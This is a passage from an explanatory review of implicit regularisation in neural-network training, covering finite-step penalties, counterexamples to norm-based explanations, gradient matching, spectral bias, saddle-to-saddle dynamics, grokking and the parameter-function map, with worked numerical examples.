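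For example, if L = ½θ², θ = 1 and η = 0.1, one step of gradient descent moves θ to 0.9. Gradient flow over time η moves it to 0.9048 on L and to 0.9003 on the modified loss. In general, using the modified loss reduces the error per step from order η² to order η³.

This penalty is unusual because it is zero at every interpolating solution, where the gradient of the loss vanishes. It cannot rank those solutions, but it can change the path of training and therefore which solution training reaches. Barrett and Dherin illustrate this with the model f(x) = abx and one training example. If x = y = 1, every pair with ab = 1 fits. Gradient flow leaves a² − b² unchanged, but each step of gradient descent multiplies it by 1 − η²r², where η is the step size and r = 1 − ab is the error. Starting from (a, b) = (2, 0), gradient flow ends at about (2.06, 0.49), steps of size 0.2 end at (2.02, 0.50), and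 steps of size 0.4 end at (1.83, 0.55). Larger steps lead to a solution with a smaller norm, until they are so large that training becomes unstable.

The derivation holds for moderate step sizes and for gradients computed on all the training data. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) gives a formula of the same form for a single step of SGD, with the loss on the current batch replacing the full loss. For Adam, according to *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023), the extra term involves roughly the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The term typically works against reducing that sum, though it can penalise the sum instead, depending on Adam's settings and the stage of training.

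### A problem on which every norm grows

Much of the early theory looked for R among norms. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a very small problem on which this fails. The task is to complete a 2×2 matrix with one hidden entry:

W₁₁ = ?, W₁₂ = 1, W₂₁ = 1, W₂₂ = 0.

The model is a product of two or more matrices, trained by gradient flow on the three known entries. Any norm stays near its minimum only if W₁₁ stays within a bounded interval, and the nuclear, Euclidean and spectral norms are smallest when W₁₁ = 0.

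The proof uses the determinant, W₁₁W₂₂ − W₁₂W₂₁, which is −1 for every exact solution. But if the factors start out balanced, the determinant of their product never changes sign under gradient flow. When it starts positive, W₁₁W₂₂ therefore stays larger than W₁₂W₂₁. As W₁₂W₂₁ approaches 1 and W₂₂ approaches 0, |W₁₁| must grow without limit, and every norm grows with it. By the time the squared loss has fallen to 0.0001, |W₁₁| must be at least 68.

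Every exact solution has rank two, but when W₁₁ is very large the matrix is close to a rank-one matrix. Razin and Cohen measure this with the effective rank, a continuous version of rank that is low when one singular value dominates. It is 2 at W₁₁ = 0, about 1.001 at W₁₁ = 100, and approaches 1 as W₁₁ grows. Training thus increases the norms without limit while bringing the matrix closer to rank one, in line with the low-rank bias of matrix factorisation.

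The argument applies only to starts with a positive determinant. Under many common distributions, including products of Gaussian matrices, a random start has a positive determinant with probability one half, and making the initial weights smaller does not change this. Razin and Cohen prove that the loss reaches zero only for two factors whose product starts at a small multiple of the identity matrix, and they rely on experiments for other cases.

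A similar result holds when the corner entry is not exactly zero. If W₂₂ is 0.01, the norms no longer go to infinity, but a positive determinant requires W₁₁ to be at least 100, whereas the solution with the smallest nuclear norm has W₁₁ = 0.01. For any particular norm, we can choose a non-zero W₂₂ that puts the trained solution's norm as far above the minimum as we like.

This rules out norms, and also quasi-norms, which satisfy a weaker triangle inequality. It does not rule out every function of the weights.

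### A single ReLU neuron

Vardi and Shamir's theorem does rule out every function of the weights, for an even simpler model. The model is one ReLU neuron, f(x) = max(0, w·x), trained by gradient flow on the squared loss from w = 0. The training data have three examples:

- (3, −1, 0), with target 16;
- (4, 2, 0), with target 18;
- (0, γ, γ), with target 0.

The first two examples force w₁ = 5 and w₂ = −1. The neuron then outputs zero on the third example for every w₃ ≤ 0, so all those values fit the data for any γ ≥ 0. The norm is smallest at w₃ = 0, which gradient flow reaches when γ = 0. Gradient flow ends with w₃ between −0.045 and −0.035 when γ = 1, between −0.12 and −0.10 when γ = 2, and between −0.22 and −0.20 when γ = 5.

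This happens because w₂ rises at first, although it ends up negative. While w₂ + w₃ is positive, the neuron gives a positive output on the third example, and training pushes w₂ and w₃ down to correct it. Once the sum becomes negative, the neuron outputs zero on that example, its gradient vanishes, and w₃ never changes again. With a larger γ, training pushes harder before this happens. The final w₃ therefore depends on an error from early in training that the final model does not make.

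Suppose that some penalty R(w) describes the bias. The points (5, −1, w₃) with w₃ ≤ 0 fit the data for every γ, but gradient flow ends at a different one for each γ. R must therefore be equally small at all of these end points. Rotating the inputs rotates the solution, and scaling the targets scales it, so R has similar sets of equal values throughout the space. Each weight vector has the same R as some slightly longer vectors that are a small perpendicular step away.

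Two vectors of equal length that point in nearly the same direction both tie with a common longer vector, so R can depend only on length. Repeating the right-angle step shows that R takes the same value at an endless series of increasing lengths. Since R never decreases with length, it is also constant between those lengths. R is therefore constant everywhere except possibly at w = 0, so it expresses no preference.

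Vardi and Shamir prove this for inputs with three or more dimensions. The result requires the flat part of the ReLU, because with a strictly increasing activation, gradient flow that fits the data always reaches the solution nearest to its starting point, as in linear regression.

They also prove that when gradient flow from zero fits the data, a ReLU neuron's final norm is at most twice the smallest possible norm. The bound holds because the distance to any interpolating solution never increases during training. In the three-example problem, the norm is only about 0.1% above the minimum, even with γ = 5. So the Euclidean norm is a good approximate description here, although no exact one exists.

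For a network with one hidden ReLU neuron, f(x) = v·max(0, w·x), the only preference that a penalty R on the weights can express is that the two layers have equal size, ‖w‖ = v. Vardi and Shamir's result depends on an assumption about where training ends, which they support with simulations but do not prove. They argue that the same difficulty arises in larger ReLU networks, since a general formula for R would have to cover the one-neuron case too.

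The penalty could still depend on the data. The penalties for early stopping and finite steps both do, since the first depends on the training inputs and the second on the loss. A penalty could also apply to the function rather than the weights. *How (Implicit) Regularization of ReLU Neural Networks Characterizes the Learned Function* (2023) gives such a penalty for wide two-layer networks whose first layer keeps its random initial weights. But training only the output layer is linear regression on fixed features, so these networks avoid the difficulty that arises when a ReLU neuron's input weights change.

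### Estimating a penalty from trained weights

When no one can derive a penalty, it may still be possible to estimate one. As mentioned earlier, Rudoler and colleagues do this by balancing a penalty against the slope that remains in the loss, a method called gradient matching:

∇R(θ) = −∇L(θ).

The researcher chooses candidate penalties R₁, …, Rᵣ and writes R = λ₁R₁ + … + λᵣRᵣ. Every weight in the network then gives one linear equation in the unknown coefficients, and least squares finds the best fit. The quality of the fit is the share of the squared length of ∇L that the estimated penalty accounts for.

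In the linear model from the previous section, with x = (1, 2) and target 5, gradient descent stopped after three steps reaches w = (0.875, 1.75). At this point −∇L is (0.625, 1.25). The gradient of the ridge penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² is λ·(0.875, 1.75), which equals −∇L when λ = 0.714. Minimising the loss plus this penalty gives the same w.

To test the method on known penalties, Rudoler and colleagues first trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 200 units under 36 combinations of ℓ1 and squared ℓ2 penalties, on ten random datasets each. The estimates were quite accurate for penalties of intermediate strength. Very weak penalties left too little signal. Very strong ones pushed many weights below 0.001 in size, where the smoothed ℓ1 penalty was quadratic and so indistinguishable from the squared ℓ2 penalty. An earlier attempt with the unsmoothed ℓ1 norm failed.

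The second test was early stopping in linear regression with ten weights, where Ali and colleagues' formula gives the exact penalty. That penalty is a symmetric 10×10 matrix with 55 free numbers, but a single trained model gives only ten equations. Rudoler and colleagues recovered the whole matrix by combining ten models trained on the same inputs with different targets. They also fitted a diagonal matrix, which has ten free numbers, to a single model. This matrix differed from the true one, but retraining with it instead of early stopping gave exactly the original weights.

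Dropout, which switches off random hidden units during training, was a harder test because no exact formula was available for these networks. In linear models, it acts like a squared penalty whose strength depends on the data. Rudoler and colleagues trained 480 classifiers on MNIST with various depths, widths and dropout rates, and fitted one ridge coefficient to each. In narrow networks, the coefficient rose sharply at high dropout rates, but the ridge penalty explained only a small part of the gradient.

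They then took ten networks with a dropout rate of 0.3 and retrained each from the same initial weights, replacing dropout with its estimated penalty. The table gives median test accuracies.

| Training | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| With dropout | 98.345 |
| Without dropout or penalty | 97.86 |
| With the estimated ridge penalty | 97.85 |

The penalty reproduced none of the benefit of dropout, which is unsurprising because the estimated coefficients were around one billionth. All the networks classified every training example correctly, but the penalised ones disagreed with their dropout counterparts on a median of 1.655% of test images.

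Using the final gradient to study interpolating solutions has a more general problem. If the linear model above trains to the end, it reaches (1, 2), where the loss gradient is zero. The estimated ridge coefficient is then also zero, even though training selected the solution with the smallest norm along the way. Rudoler and colleagues also have a version of the method that uses individual training steps, which they tested on Barrett and Dherin's step-size penalty. But this version needs a reference path to show how the weights would have moved without the effect under study.

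### Why a good fit does not identify the penalty

Even a large gradient may not distinguish between candidate penalties. At the weights (1, 1), the ℓ1 norm |w₁| + |w₂| and half the squared ℓ2 norm, ½(w₁² + w₂²), both have gradient (1, 1). If −∇L is (0.3, 0.3), any mixture of the two penalties whose coefficients add up to 0.3 fits perfectly, including either penalty alone.

This is collinearity, a familiar problem in regression. It also makes the estimates unreliable when the gradients are only close to parallel. At the weights (1, 1.01), the ℓ1 and ℓ2 gradients are (1, 1) and (1, 1.01), and the loss gradient above implies a pure ℓ1 penalty. But if we measure −∇L as (0.3, 0.301), the estimated coefficients become 0.2 for ℓ1 and 0.1 for ℓ2, so an error of 0.001 in one component moves a third of the penalty from ℓ1 to ℓ2. More weights help only if they provide different information. Training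 on further datasets can also help, because the candidates' gradients may differ more at the new weights.

If the true penalty is not among the candidates, more data cannot fix the problem. Least squares returns the best-fitting combination of the candidates it is given, and with enough free coefficients that combination can fit perfectly without being the true penalty. In the early-stopping test, for example, the diagonal matrix had ten coefficients for ten equations, so it could match the gradient exactly as long as no weight was zero. Retraining does not catch this error. As Rudoler and colleagues explain, retraining with any penalty that has the right gradient at the trained weights will lead back to those weights, provided that the penalised loss curves upwards there and retraining ends up nearby.

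Different data can reveal the error. In the linear model that stopped at (0.875, 1.75), retraining with either the ridge penalty or an unsquared penalty, 1.398·‖w‖, gives the original weights. If the target changes from 5 to 10, three steps of gradient descent and the ridge penalty both give (1.75, 3.5), but the unsquared penalty gives (1.875, 3.75). If the target stays at 5 and the input changes to (1, 0), the ridge penalty fails too. It gives w₁ = 2.92, whereas three steps of gradient descent give 1.36.

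## Which patterns networks learn first

The final weights of a training run are one observation of the inductive bias, but researchers can also test the thousands of intermediate networks that the run passes through. These tests show that networks learn some kinds of pattern long before others. Whether training prefers the early patterns, and will end at a solution built from them, depends on why they come early and on what happens in training after the network has fitted the data.

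### Low frequencies before high ones

We can write almost any function as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Spectral bias is the tendency of networks to fit the target function's low-frequency waves, which vary slowly with the input, before its high-frequency ones.

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer ReLU network on a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies 5, 10, …, 50, sampled at 200 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. During training they measured how much of each wave the network's output contained. The network learned the low frequencies first, even when the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the lowest frequency to 1 for the highest, so that the highest-frequency wave contributed a hundred times as much to the squared error as the lowest. Zhi-Qin John Xu and colleagues independently found the same pattern at about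 the same time and named it the frequency principle.

Rahaman and colleagues also trained a network to tell two classes of MNIST digits apart after adding a wave to the target values, and measured the validation loss against the clean targets. A low-frequency wave did lasting damage. With a high-frequency wave, the validation loss dipped early, when the network had learned the digits but not yet the wave, and then rose. Making the high-frequency wave larger hardly affected the lowest point of the loss, so stopping training there would have kept the network from learning most of the noise.

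*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) reports that spectral bias also appears in modern image classifiers. But the training changes that improved test accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall and lower frequencies near the examples of each class. A general preference for low frequencies is therefore too simple an explanation of why these classifiers generalise.

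### The neural tangent kernel

For very wide networks we can derive the order of learning. Let rᵢ = f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ be the error on training example i, and let the loss be ½Σrᵢ². One step of gradient descent changes the weights by −η Σⱼ rⱼ∇f(xⱼ), where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. To first order, this changes the output on xᵢ by

−η Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) rⱼ, where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

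K is the tangent kernel mentioned earlier, usually called the neural tangent kernel. It measures how much a training step that corrects the output on one input also changes the output on another.

In the lazy limit of infinite width, K stays at its initial value throughout training. The errors then follow a linear equation, and for small steps the error along each eigenvector of the kernel matrix shrinks as exp(−ηλt), where λ is the eigenvalue and t is the number of steps. When the component with λ = 1 has fallen to 1% of its initial size, the component with λ = 0.01 is still at about 95%, and it needs a hundred times as many steps to reach 1%.

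An example with two training inputs shows why the slow components tend to be the high-frequency ones. Suppose the inputs are similar, so that K is 1 between each input and itself and 0.9 between the two. The eigenvectors of K are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1.9, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.1. A training step on one input changes the output on the other almost as much, so the network corrects the error the two inputs share 19 times as fast as the difference between their errors. A high-frequency function needs different outputs on neighbouring inputs, so learning it depends on the slower correction.

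For data spread evenly over a sphere, the eigenvectors correspond to spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine waves on a sphere. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (Basri, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019) calculated the eigenvalue for each frequency and used these to predict learning times, which matched those of both shallow and deep networks. For other data or architectures, the eigenvectors are different, so "low frequency" has to mean "large eigenvalue", whatever the functions look like.

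The derivation fails for networks that learn features, because their kernel changes during training. A network can learn a component with a tiny initial eigenvalue faster once it develops features that suit that component, and the component's error then no longer follows the exponential formula. Simon and colleagues note that fixed-kernel calculations often overestimate how many examples a network needs. They also cite recent evidence that the fine-tuning of language models is nearly linear in the weights, so the fixed-kernel theory may describe fine-tuning better than it describes pretraining.

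### One step at a time from small weights

When the initial weights are small, the loss often stays flat for a long time, drops suddenly, and flattens again. This happened in the matrix factorisation described earlier, where the singular values 3 and 1 appeared one after the other. The flat stretches occur near saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle learning.

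Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) give one explanation for several architectures in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. They use "unit" to mean a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head (the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the input). If a network with one unit is trained until it can improve no further, adding a second unit whose weights are all zero doesn't change the function. In the architectures where this construction applies, the gradient also remains zero. But two units could usually fit the data better, so this point is typically a saddle in the wider network's loss. Saddles of this kind exist for every number of units.

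The paths between the saddles also keep the function simple. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as one. If training leaves a saddle by separating one unit from the rest, the network behaves as if it had gained a single unit until it reaches the next saddle. The number of effective units therefore measures how simple the function is. This number is the rank in a linear network, the number of kinks in a ReLU network, and the number of heads in an attention model.

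The reason only one unit should separate at a time depends on the architecture. In linear networks, the weights grow exponentially at rates that depend on the data, so the direction with the strongest correlation between input and output gets far ahead. In simplified attention models, a unit's relative growth rate increases with its size. Suppose two units follow dv/dt = v² and start at 0.010 and 0.005. When the first reaches 1, the second has only reached 0.0099. If both had grown exponentially at the same rate, the second would have reached 0.5.

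Zhang, Saxe and Latham confirmed the predictions that follow from this difference in simulations. Adding heads shortens the plateaus of the attention model, because the largest initial weights are then closer together, but adding units to a linear network has little effect. If all the correlations in the data are equally strong, a linear network learns everything after a single plateau, while the attention model still learns in steps.

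The explanation usually does not apply when the random initial weights are large, because training then starts too far from the relevant saddles. It can also fail for networks with tanh activations. These start out with nearly rank-one weights, as linear networks do, but rank-one weights do not make a tanh network act like a single unit, so it need not approach the next saddle. The analysis of the dynamics covers only two-layer networks. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves a result about the first step in deeper ReLU networks. Along the best direction for leaving the saddle at zero, the largest singular value of layer ℓ is at least ℓ^¼ times as large as any other, which is a factor of 2 at layer 16.

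Work on transformers has found similar stages. In *Focus and Dilution* (2026), the weights outside the attention block quickly become close to rank one, while the attention weights stay near their small initial values. This happens because the attention weights have no first-order effect on the loss near zero. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) studies a task in which several earlier positions matter to different degrees. All the heads first attend to the most important position, and the model learns the second and third most important positions later. The paper's theorems do not require vanishingly small initial weights.

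A more complicated target can be quicker to learn than a simpler one, so we cannot tell how early a network will learn a function just from the length of its formula. Suppose there are d inputs, each +1 or −1. If the target is x₁x₂x₃, finding just one of the three relevant inputs does not reduce the network's error. If the target is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, the network can find them one at a time. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* measures this difference with the "leap", roughly the largest number of new inputs that a network must discover at once, and conjectures a training time of about d^max(leap, 2). With a thousand inputs, that is on the order of a billion for the single product and a million for the sum.

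### Means and covariances before finer structure

Real images and text rarely come with a known list of waves or relevant inputs. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) instead ranks patterns by the statistics needed to describe them. First-order statistics are averages, such as the mean brightness of each pixel. Second-order statistics add covariances, which measure how pairs of pixels vary together. Higher-order statistics involve three or more pixels at once.

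They trained image classifiers on ordinary data for 65,536 steps and tested them during training on two kinds of artificial image. One test changed the low-order statistics of real images, for example by shifting pictures of dogs so that their means and covariances matched those of another class. A network that relies on these statistics should assign the edited pictures to the other class. The other test used random images that shared a class's low-order statistics but were otherwise as random as possible. A network that needs only these statistics should classify the random images correctly.

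Networks passed both tests early in training but failed them later. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, one architecture assigned over 40% of the images with edited means and covariances to the target class after 1,024 steps. On the random images, accuracy peaked earlier and lower when only first-order statistics matched than when second-order statistics matched too. By the end of training, accuracy on the artificial images had often fallen below 10%. Model size made little difference. Accuracy declined little on simple datasets such as MNIST, probably because random images with the right means and covariances already look like digits.

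For language, Belrose and colleagues used n-grams, sequences of n tokens (words or pieces of words). They proved that n-gram frequencies play the same role for text as these statistics do for images. They generated text in which each token depended only on overall token frequencies (unigram text) or only on the previous token (bigram text). They then tested checkpoints of the Pythia language models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on this text. The loss reached a low point first on unigram text and then on bigram text, both between steps 64 and 256 of training. It rose until about step 1,024 as the models learned more of the structure of real language, and then fell again.

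The second fall seems to have a different cause. Late in training, the largest model's loss decreased over the course of each artificial passage, so the model was apparently working out the passage's statistics from the text it had already read. Early in training, its loss was the same at every position. A model can thus do well on the same test for different reasons at two stages of training, and a curve of average loss would not show the difference.

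### Grokking

In the image experiments, the early patterns could not fit all the training data, so it is unsurprising that networks went on to learn others. Grokking makes it harder to infer which solutions training prefers from what a network learns first, because the network's first solution already classifies every training example correctly. The network then performs badly on test data for a long time, and eventually generalises almost perfectly. Power and colleagues first described this in small networks trained on arithmetic.

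The usual task is addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. There are 12,769 pairs of numbers, and the network trains on some of them. It first memorises the answers for these pairs, and later it usually learns a rule that works for all pairs.

*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) shows how weight decay can cause the change in a model with only three weights, ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, trained to add three numbers from the single example 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If the weights start at (4, 1, −5), gradient descent on the squared error moves them along (1, 1, 1) to (5, 2, −4), which fits the example but gives 1 + 2 + 3 = −3. Without weight decay, training would end there. Weight decay of strength λ slowly shrinks the part left over from the starting weights, (4, 1, −5), which has no effect on the training example, and the weights approach (1, 1, 1). The first phase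 has rate 3 and the second has rate λ, so with λ = 0.001 the second is 3,000 times slower. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) establishes the same two phases for a general class of regression models.

Classification is more complicated because the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) start from this fact in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They suppose that the network contains two circuits (internal mechanisms that compute an answer), one that memorises and one that generalises. Larger logits (the scores for each class) reduce the cross-entropy, but they require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Training therefore gradually strengthens the more efficient circuit, the one that produces larger logits for the same weight norm. The memorising circuit has to store every example, so it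 becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, while the generalising circuit's efficiency stays the same. Above some critical dataset size, the generalising circuit is more efficient. The network still memorises first because it learns the generalising circuit more slowly, for reasons that Varma and colleagues leave open.

Varma and colleagues tested this on one-layer transformers. Networks trained on random labels, which can only memorise, needed a larger weight norm to reach the same logits when the dataset was larger, while networks that had learned the rule did not. To test the more surprising prediction, "ungrokking", they trained networks on all the pairs until the networks had learned the rule, then continued training on a subset. When the subset was small enough, test accuracy fell to nearly zero. As the theory predicts, the size at which this happened did not depend on the strength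 of weight decay. I find this the strongest part of the evidence, because the order of learning cannot explain why networks that already had the general rule switched to memorisation.

If weight decay drives the change, stronger weight decay should bring it sooner. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) predicts a delay proportional to the logarithm of how far the weight norm must fall, divided by the weight decay strength λ. The table shows its results for arithmetic modulo 97, with ten runs per setting. The last column multiplies the delay by λ and divides by the logarithm, so it should be constant if the formula is exactly right.

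| Weight decay λ | Runs that generalised | Mean steps until generalisation | Adjusted delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 625 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 530 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 447 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 434 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | – |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | – | – |

The formula explains most of the variation in delay between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1, though the adjusted delay still falls by about 30%. At λ = 0.01 it predicts a delay of more than 100,000 steps, so those runs may have been too short. Very strong weight decay prevents generalisation. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) also finds that delays in modular addition follow the predicted scaling. Penalties other than the squared norm can work too, as *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) induces grokking with penalties that favour sparse or low-rank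 weights.

### Grokking without weight decay

Weight decay is enough to produce grokking in these experiments, but grokking can also occur without it. Varma and colleagues acknowledged this in 2023 and suggested that the implicit bias of gradient descent might have a similar effect.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that rounding errors keep many networks from grokking without weight decay. Once a network has fitted its training data, most of each update scales up the logits, which lowers the loss without changing any prediction. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number much smaller than one ten-millionth to 1 gives exactly 1. When the correct logit exceeds the others by about 17, the computed loss and the gradient for the correct class can therefore be exactly zero, and learning stalls.

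Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential function in the loss with one that grows more slowly. Networks then grokked without regularisation on modular addition, a parity task and a small subset of MNIST, while their weight norms rose substantially. This rules out a falling norm as a general explanation of grokking. It is weaker evidence against the efficiency explanation, which concerns the size of the logits relative to the norm. The margin theorems show that gradient descent can improve a similar ratio while the norm grows. However, they assume a loss with an exponential tail, which the replacement loss does not have.

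The same experiments show that the order of learning can depend on how the inputs are encoded. The standard encoding represents each number by 113 inputs, one of which is on. When Prieto and colleagues instead gave each number a random 14-bit code, training and test accuracy rose together. The arithmetic was the same, but memorising was harder and no longer came first.

Accuracy curves can also make the change look more sudden than it is. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained 20 networks on addition modulo 31 with weight decay and updates of fixed length, so that the weights kept moving even when the gradient was small. Between steps 4,500 and 12,000, every network classified all its training pairs correctly and its training loss varied by less than 8%, while test accuracy rose from zero to above 90%. The hidden features became useful well before the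 network's own output layer could use them effectively. A new output layer, fitted to those features using only the training pairs, reached 90% test accuracy more than 3,000 steps before the network did.

### From learned first to preferred at the end

In the lazy regime, the patterns a network learns first are also the ones favored in its final solution. As *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) explains, spectral bias acts much like a penalty that weights each component by the inverse of its eigenvalue λ. A component with λ = 0.01 is learned a hundred times more slowly than one with λ = 1, and its penalty weight is a hundred times as large. The final solution therefore uses slow components only as far as needed to fit the data.

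*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) gives a model that shows when the inference can fail outside that regime. The label y is +1 or −1. One input, εy, determines the label, but ε is small. The other d inputs are pure noise. The model's output is uv times the informative input plus a weighted sum of the noise inputs, and the training set has n examples. Because ε is small, uv grows slowly, so the model first uses the noise inputs to fit the training labels.

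If d is greater than n, the noise inputs can fit every label exactly. For small ε they do so before uv has grown much. No error is then left to train on, so the model keeps the pattern it learned first and test accuracy stays near chance. If d is somewhat less than n, the noise inputs can still classify nearly all the training examples correctly, but they cannot remove all the squared error. Training on the remaining error slowly increases uv until the informative input accounts for the labels and the noise weights fade. With n = 400, d = 360 and ε = 0.01, the model eventually reached 100% test accuracy without weight decay.

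Both cases start with the same fast and slow patterns, so early training would not reveal which solution the model will end with. That depends on whether the fast pattern can reduce the loss to its minimum. Weight decay changes that minimum and, in this model, disfavors the general rule. The informative input is so weak that the model needs large values of u and v to use it. The smallest possible penalty for a contribution of size θ is λ|θ|/ε, or 100λ|θ| when ε = 0.01. With λ = 0.001, the model never reached 95% test accuracy.

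## Random sampling of weights: separating architecture from optimiser

The architecture and the optimiser both shape the result of a training run, so a training curve cannot show how much of the inductive bias comes from each. Random sampling removes the optimiser. In this procedure, called guess and check, the experimenter draws all the weights at random, keeps the network if it fits the training data, discards it otherwise, and repeats. If the networks kept also do well on test data, their performance cannot be due to gradient descent.

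A network with two weights shows how this can work. It outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive and 0 otherwise, and both weights are drawn independently from the same Gaussian distribution centred on zero. On the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the outputs depend only on the signs of w₁, w₂ and w₁ + w₂. The outputs 1, 1, 1 have probability 1/4, and so do 0, 0, 0. Four other combinations have probability 1/8 each, and the last two (1, 1, 0 and 0, 0, 1) are impossible.

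Suppose the only training example is (1, 0) with label 1. Half of all random draws of the weights fit it, and three quarters of those also output 1 on (1, 1). A learner that chose uniformly at random among all the labellings that fit the example would output 1 there only half the time. The difference comes entirely from the architecture and the distribution of the weights.

### The parameter-function map

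The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied this map in a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible functions, and the network can express almost all of them.

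They drew up to ten billion settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions came up again and again, whereas ten billion draws would almost certainly all give different functions if every function were equally likely. The probability of the r-th most common function was close to 1/(r · ln 2¹²⁸), or about 1/(89r). The most common function therefore had a probability of about 1%, compared with 3 × 10⁻³⁹ under a uniform distribution. If the formula held for all 2¹²⁸ functions, their probabilities would range over 39 orders of magnitude, but a sample of this size can only confirm the top of that range. Gaussian and uniform weights with various spreads gave nearly the same curve.

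The frequent functions were simple ones. To measure simplicity, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as the string of its 128 outputs, in a fixed order of the inputs, and computed the string's Lempel–Ziv complexity. This is a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity that depends on how many new patterns turn up as one reads the string from start to finish. All the high-probability functions had low complexity, in line with a bound that Dingle and colleagues had derived for a broad class of input-output maps:

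P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b).

Here P(f) is the probability that random weights give the function f, K̃(f) is its approximate complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the map but not on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the largest probability a function can have.

The bound is only an upper limit, so it rules out frequent complex functions but allows a simple function to be rare, and it does not prove that any particular map is biased. The link between simplicity and probability does not depend on a single complexity measure, since probability also correlated with the length of the shortest Boolean expression for the function and with two measures of how sensitive the output is to changes in the input. A convolutional network with random weights, applied to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, showed a similar correlation, with labellings tending to be more probable when fewer of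 the images lay near a decision boundary.

Part of this simplicity bias is a tendency to give nearly all inputs the same output. In 2019, Mingard and colleagues proved that when a single unit with n binary inputs and no constant term has random weights, the number of inputs on which it outputs 1 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. The two-weight network is the case n = 2, where the counts 0, 1, 2 and 3 each have probability 1/4 if we include the input (0, 0), which always gives 0. For n = 7, such a unit has an 8.6% probability of outputting 1 on at most ten of the 128 inputs. For a function drawn uniformly from all 2¹²⁸ possible functions, that probability is below 10⁻²⁴. Mingard and colleagues also proved that adding ReLU layers strengthens the tendency towards one-sided outputs.

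### Weakening the bias

A correlation between simplicity and frequency does not show that simplicity bias makes trained networks generalise, since some other property of the same networks could be responsible. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) therefore varied the bias in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* They used ten-layer tanh networks, whose behaviour depends on the standard deviation σ of the random weights. When σ is large, the network enters a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and its simplicity bias weakens. ReLU networks would not have been suitable because they hardly change with σ.

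They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 seven-bit inputs and tested them on the other 64. For simple target functions, networks with σ = 8 generalised much worse than networks with σ = 1. Both did badly on very complex targets. The learned functions were typically simpler than the target when σ = 1 and more complex when σ = 8.

Considerable simplicity bias remained at σ = 8. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but the average probability is 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so each had a probability of only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so the probability of each must fall as 2⁻ᴷ to offset this growth. At σ = 1 it fell about that fast, and every level of complexity had a similar total probability. If the probability of each function fell only as 2^(−K/2), the functions of complexity 40 would together be about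 a thousand times as likely as those of complexity 20. Most sampled functions can therefore be complex even when each simple function is far more likely than each complex one.

The experimenters also discarded every solution above a maximum complexity. Changing this maximum hardly affected the error of the σ = 1 networks, as long as it stayed above the target's complexity. The error of a learner that picked uniformly among the functions that fit the training data rose steadily with the maximum.

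σ also sets the starting point of SGD, which could affect generalisation for reasons unrelated to the parameter-function map. Mingard, Rees and colleagues checked this for the Boolean task by multiplying the prior probability of each level of complexity by the chance that the best functions at that level fit a random training set. The product predicted the complexity of SGD's solutions well at both values of σ, so the change in the map seems to account for most of the difference. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, larger σ also meant more complex random functions and higher test error, but these tasks were too big for the same calculation. Large initial weights might have harmed training there in some other way, for example by pushing it towards the lazy regime. The experiments also only weaken the simplicity bias, since nobody found a way to make it much stronger.

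### SGD compared with Bayesian sampling

Guess and check samples from a Bayesian posterior. The prior P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f. Conditioning on noiseless training data S removes every function that misfits the data and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest, which gives the posterior P(f | S). If SGD finds each function with about its posterior probability, the optimiser adds little bias of its own.

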